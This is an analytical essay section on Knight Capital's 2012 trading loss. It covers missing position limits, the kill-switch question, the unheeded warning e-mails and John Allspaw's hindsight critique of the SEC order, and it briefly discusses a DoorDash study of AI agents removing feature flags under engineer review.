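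Chandratre and Datar (2026), in *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, describe how DoorDash used AI agents to remove feature flags. An agent first looks up the flag's current value in the live system, because the default in the code may be different. An engineer confirms the value, and another agent then removes the flag and the unused code, updates or deletes the related tests, and submits the change for review. Of 50 removals, engineers accepted 31 at the first attempt and 14 after minor revisions. The other five needed substantial work by an engineer.

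In all five failures, the agent missed one or two links in a long chain of code spread over several files. Tangled code also reportedly discouraged Knight's engineers from removing Power Peg, so these agents were least reliable on the kind of job that Knight had put off. An order flag would be harder still to remove, because DoorDash has a central record of each flag's current value, while an agent working on SMARS would have had to find every other system that might still set the bit.

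None of these studies measured how often a stale flag causes a failure. Mahdavi-Hezaveh and her co-authors counted practices, Tërnava measured lifespans, and Chandratre and Datar counted successful removals. The DoorDash engineers also use Knight's failure to illustrate the danger. They describe it as the reuse of a stale feature flag that triggered "$460M in unintended trades", but $460 million was Knight's loss, and the trades were worth billions.

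Removal may still be worthwhile, because it has become cheap. DoorDash's agents cost an average of $4.79 per flag. At that price, removal pays for itself if leaving the flag in place has more than about a one in 200,000 chance of causing a $1 million failure. Including an engineer's time to confirm the value and review the change would raise the cost considerably. Nobody has published the actual chance of failure.

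## Limits, stop controls and warnings, and the charge of hindsight

Verifying releases and removing old code keep faults out of a live system. Another view is that some faults will get in anyway, so a firm should decide beforehand how to stop them. Daniel Hawke, who headed the unit that investigated Knight, argued this in the SEC's press release, saying brokers must ask what would happen if each component malfunctioned and what safety nets would limit the harm.

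Research on accidents offers some support. Min and Borch (2022), in *Systemic Failures and Organizational Risk Management in Algorithmic Trading*, apply to automated markets the idea of a "normal accident", a failure caused by how the parts of a complex, fast system interact, which care with each part cannot rule out. If they are right, Knight was bound to release a serious fault eventually, and its worst mistake was to let a single fault destroy most of the company's value.

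### The controls around SMARS

Knight had controls against mistaken orders, but most of them checked orders before they reached SMARS. According to the SEC, these controls were in the customer interface, the order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. They did not block the 212 parent orders because those orders were genuine. The fault arose later, when SMARS turned parent orders into child orders. Badizadegan explains that Knight built SMARS for speed and left most risk checks to the trading servers.

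SMARS had one relevant control, a cap that kept an order's price within 9.5 per cent of the best price in the market. The cap did not apply to the 212 orders, because it excluded orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the opening auction. It also limited only the price, while Power Peg's fault was in the quantity.

The SEC's main example of a missing control is a comparison between the orders entering SMARS and the orders leaving it. For a parent order of Q shares, a separate program could add the shares already filled, F, to the shares in child orders still open at the exchanges, O. It would allow a new child order for c shares only if F + O + c is no more than Q. With a parent order for 1,000 shares and child orders of 100, it would block the eleventh child order, and Knight would have bought no extra shares.

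This is harder to build than it looks. In a comment on the Kitchen Soap essay about the SEC order, JC pointed out that a router has to keep track of cancellations, rejected cancellations, dropped connections and unpredictable delays. A program that miscounts any of these will block good orders. JC therefore also wanted an independent gateway to cap the damage whatever the router did.

Knight had a limit that could have served as such a cap, but nothing enforced it. When Knight's systems received an execution that they could not match to the unfilled part of a parent order, they put the shares in the "33 Account", and Power Peg's surplus shares went there too. The account had a gross limit of $2 million, which counts shares owned and shares owed together without offsetting them. SMARS kept sending orders after the account passed the limit.

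Enforcement depended on people watching a monitor called PMON. Senior staff saw large positions building up in the 33 Account at the opening, but PMON did not show the account's limit, so they had to know it already. PMON also sent no automatic alerts and fell behind when trading was heavy, which made its reports inaccurate that morning. The account held positions from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the new ones came from. Another Knight trading group did have strategies that shut down automatically when they breached their profit-and-loss limits.

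### How much a limit would have saved

Knight's unwanted positions totaled $6.65 billion gross. They grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second over 45 minutes, so a binding limit of $2 million would have taken effect within about a second. The $460 million loss was about $10 million for each minute of delay, or seven cents for each dollar of unwanted position.

The same rates give an estimate for higher limits.

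| Automatic limit on unwanted positions | Time to reach it | Estimated loss |
|---|---|---|
| $2 million | 0.8 seconds | $140,000 |
| $100 million | 41 seconds | $7 million |
| $1 billion | 6 minutes 46 seconds | $69 million |
| No limit | 45 minutes | $460 million |

These figures assume that positions grew steadily, that the account recorded every trade immediately, that the block stopped all further trading, and that the loss grew in proportion to the positions. None of these assumptions is quite true. Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, in *Why did flawed trade software not trigger a shutdown*, compared that morning's trading on the NYSE with the average for the previous seven days. Volume was 12 per cent above average in the first minute and 116 per cent above it by the third, and it peaked at 9:58. Knight's positions therefore probably grew slowly at first. At a fiftieth of the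 average rate, they would have taken about 40 seconds to reach $2 million.

Some orders already at the exchanges would also have filled after the block. But smaller positions would have moved prices less, so the estimates for the lower limits may be too high.

The SEC does not say how often the 33 Account exceeded its $2 million limit on ordinary days. If it did so regularly, an automatic block would have kept interrupting the business, and Knight would have had to raise the limit. But even a block set at $1 billion, 500 times higher, would have kept the estimated loss to less than a fifth of the $365 million Knight held in cash.

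### Whether Knight had a kill switch

A kill switch stops a running system at once. *Knightmare* says that Knight had none, and TechWell said much the same in August 2012. But *The Knight Capital Disaster* says that "the kill switch was flipped" at 10:15, and later describes the same moment as a decision to shut down trading for the day.

A Wall Street Journal report quoted on Slashdot suggests that the New York Stock Exchange may have stopped Knight's trading. NYSE officials first called Knight at about 9:35 and had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". No other account says that the exchange stopped the trading.

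The SEC does not say whether a switch existed. It found that Knight had no procedures for halting SMARS when the router malfunctioned, and no clear guidance for technology staff on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Staff must have had some way to stop the orders, because the orders did stop. Perhaps Knight could shut down all its trading but had no quick way to stop SMARS alone and no rule about who should decide. This inference would explain the delay, and it is consistent with all the accounts except perhaps the Journal's.

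Shutting down everything would have been drastic because Knight was a designated market maker for more than 600 securities, according to INSEAD Knowledge's *Knight Capital Group*. A designated market maker undertakes to keep buying and selling particular shares. Staff who expected to find the fault at any moment had a reason to keep looking. They went through eight sets of software before they understood what had happened, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight Trading Loss Linked to Dormant Software*.

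The time of the shutdown is also uncertain. Silver-Greenberg and colleagues found that NYSE volume fell sharply after 9:58 and was close to normal by 10:15. Knight may have shut down in stages, which would explain why some later writers give the earlier time and others the later.

Vj, a reader of *Knightmare*, thought Knight had in effect used a rollback as its kill switch, and wanted a "big red switch" that would stop the orders whatever had caused them. Another reader, CFC, suggested switching instantly to a second set of servers running the previous version. At Knight, that would have started Power Peg on all of those servers.

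Michael Chin, who ran a company selling risk-management software, said in Markets Media's *Taming Runaway Algos in the Wake of Knight* that monitoring must be kept outside the trading system. Otherwise, he said, a spreading failure could disable the monitoring too.

A stop switch is also of little use if the staff on hand lack the authority to use it. One of Seven's readers, darkfader, asked why technicians got the blame when they had no authority to stop the system. Another, thenrio, told a second-hand story about a trading desk in Hong Kong that lost €4 million in four minutes before its operator stopped it. At Knight's average rate of loss, stopping within four minutes would have kept the loss to about $40 million. That is far more than an automatic limit would have allowed, but Knight could have survived it.

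### The 97 e-mails

Knight's staff received 97 e-mails before the market opened that gave them a chance to find the fault. The messages, called "BNET rejects", mentioned SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled". They began at about 8:01 a.m. and arrived about every 55 seconds on average.

The SEC found that Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and that staff generally did not review them when they arrived. The warning was badly routed, because it went to a group of people who had no instruction to treat it as urgent. Alert fatigue, the tendency of people who receive many warnings to stop responding to them, may also have contributed, if staff had once read such messages and given up because most were harmless. But nobody has published how many they received on a normal day.

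The wording of the messages may not have helped. Knight had stopped using Power Peg nine years earlier, so some recipients may never have heard of it, and a message that an old function is disabled sounds reassuring. The SEC says a procedure that made these messages part of Knight's monitoring could have prevented the failure, but that would have worked only if the procedure sent them to someone who knew what Power Peg was and could keep SMARS out of the market.

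Knight also failed to use the e-mails after 9:30, although staff were searching for a fault and the messages named both the router and the function. This failure may have cost Knight more than the earlier one, because by then staff had a reason to look at the messages.

### Allspaw's objection

John Allspaw, an engineer in web operations, wrote the Kitchen Soap essay in October 2013 for engineers who expected the SEC order to explain the failure. He objected most to the order's counterfactuals, statements about what people failed to do or should have done. No second technician checked the release, but this does not explain why the first one thought the job was finished. Allspaw argues that people do what makes sense to them, given their goals and what they can see at the time. An explanation has to recover that point of view from the people who did the work.

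Allspaw also thought the size of the loss distorted people's judgement of the decisions that led to it. He asked whether readers would think Knight more careful if the same events had cost it $1,000. The SEC calls Knight's controls inadequate, but Knight had the same controls the day before the failure, when few people would have called them that. Allspaw argued that if only an accident can show that a control was not "appropriate", the word doesn't describe how good the control was.

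He also did not accept that written procedures would have made Knight safe. He cited the safety engineer Nancy Leveson, who found that the Space Shuttle's software still had worrying gaps although NASA was spending $100 million a year to maintain it. He argued that procedures can even do harm, writing that the firefighters who died in the Mann Gulch forest fire of 1949 were those who obeyed the rule to carry their tools everywhere.

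Allspaw also defended the rollback as a natural response to trouble after a release, and thought the SEC order implied that it was surprising. The order says only that the rollback made things worse, which is true, but it does not mention that rolling back was sensible for people who did not know about Power Peg.

He ended with questions he would have put to Knight's staff, including these:

- What made the technician confident that all eight servers had the new code, and what could have shown that one did not?
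- Had the system sent "BNET reject" e-mails before? Did the recipients trust them, and did the messages contain enough information to act on?
- What suggested a rollback to the team, and had they seen similar symptoms before?
- Which measurements did they follow, and did they have to improvise new tools?
- How did they communicate, did they decide together or act alone, and did anyone outside the technical teams direct them?

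Badizadegan's unconfirmed account, published ten years later, answers a few of these questions. He says the technician was confident because the script had reported success, and the team chose a rollback after debugging logs pointed to SMARS. Allspaw had also worried that Knight might have fired the engineer who made the release. Badizadegan says the engineer still worked at the merged company in 2016, while every manager above him, up to the chief technology officer, had resigned or been fired.

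Allspaw also asks where Knight got its confidence in its controls, and the SEC order contains an answer. In 2011 Knight's compliance, business and technology staff listed the firm's existing controls, confirmed that each worked as intended and concluded that Knight met the SEC's rule. They did not ask what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned. This is the kind of explanation Allspaw wanted, but he skips the order's paragraphs on this review as "just more about compliance".

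He also dismissed the order's whole section on capital limits as little use for explaining or preventing the failure. This is the weakest part of his critique. The section helps to explain why senior staff did not act sooner. That morning they could see a growing position, but it was in an account that mixed several sources, and the monitor was running late and displayed no limit. The section also describes the control that would have done most to reduce the loss.

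### Whether the limits were hindsight

JC's main objection to Allspaw was that the SEC had required these limits before the accident, so asking for them was not hindsight. The market access rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011) required brokers to have controls reasonably designed to "prevent the entry of orders" above "appropriate pre-set credit or capital thresholds".

The dates support JC. The SEC adopted the rule in November 2010, and most of it applied from 14 July 2011. An SEC notice, *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access*, extended the deadline for the part on capital limits to 30 November 2011, still eight months before Knight's failure. Nasdaq settled a case under the rule in December 2011, according to WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. The firm was Jefferies, which later designed Knight's rescue. Knight's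 $12 million penalty was less than three per cent of what the failure cost it.

Allspaw replied that the rule was "far from exact" and that ten trading firms would give ten different answers if asked what limit is appropriate. He is right that the wording is inexact. WilmerHale noted in 2013 that the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule. According to the legal publisher Mondaq, the answers to common questions that SEC staff published in April 2014 left the choice of threshold to a firm's "reasonable business judgment".

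But PMON could not block an order at any threshold, so Knight would not have complied under any reading of "appropriate". The ten firms might have chosen limits anywhere from $2 million to $1 billion, and by the estimates above, any limit in that range would have kept Knight solvent.

The charge of hindsight is more convincing against the SEC's suggestion of comparing orders entering SMARS with orders leaving it. The rule required controls against erroneous and duplicate orders but did not mention that check, which the SEC offered as an example once it knew how SMARS had failed. The same is true of double-checking the release and retesting Power Peg.

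Richard Cook, a safety researcha whom Allspaw quotes in the essay, questioned whether anyone could write the unbiased account Allspaw seemed to want. In laboratory experiments, people who know the outcome of a decision judge the decision by it, even after researchers warn them about this bias. Cook added that investigators name only the causes they think someone can change, so reports on air crashes do not list gravity. Allspaw largely agreed and replied that people construct the truth about an accident instead of finding it.

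If Cook is right, a post-mortem by Knight's own engineers would also have been biased, though more informative. His point applies less to the market access rule, because the SEC wrote it in 2010, before Knight's failure. But the SEC did know the outcome when it chose which of Knight's failings to emphasise.

### The loss of October 2011

The SEC and Allspaw disagree most clearly about an earlier, smaller accident. In October 2011 Knight used test data for a weekend disaster-recovery exercise. One of its market-making desks left the data in place by mistake, and on Monday morning its system used the data to quote prices in the real market. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

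Knight responded to the earlier accident by restricting the system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. The SEC considered this too narrow, because Knight had guarded against a repeat of the same accident without asking whether its other systems could also send mistaken orders. Allspaw thought the SEC's criticism was a textbook case of hindsight bias, because the SEC was picking out one past event in light of what came later.

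Allspaw has a point about how the earlier loss looked at the time. It was less than two per cent of the later one and came from a different mistake in a different system. Nothing about it suggested a problem with SMARS, let alone Power Peg. A large trading firm presumably has many small accidents, and it cannot review all its controls after each one.

But the SEC has the better argument on this question. It asked what would stop any system that sent mistaken orders, which did not require Knight to foresee Power Peg. Every broker already had to consider this under the market access rule. The loss came after most of the rule had taken effect and within two months of the deadline for capital limits. The desk involved had further trading errors in the months before July 2012, when Knight added it to the written description of its controls. One of the three changes was an automatic stop for the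 system that had just failed, so Knight had already seen the value of one.

Knight was not necessarily unusually careless. Badizadegan writes that after August 2012 some other trading firms quietly admitted that they had followed similar practices and had been lucky. He says the whole industry then adopted checks on orders just before they reach the market.
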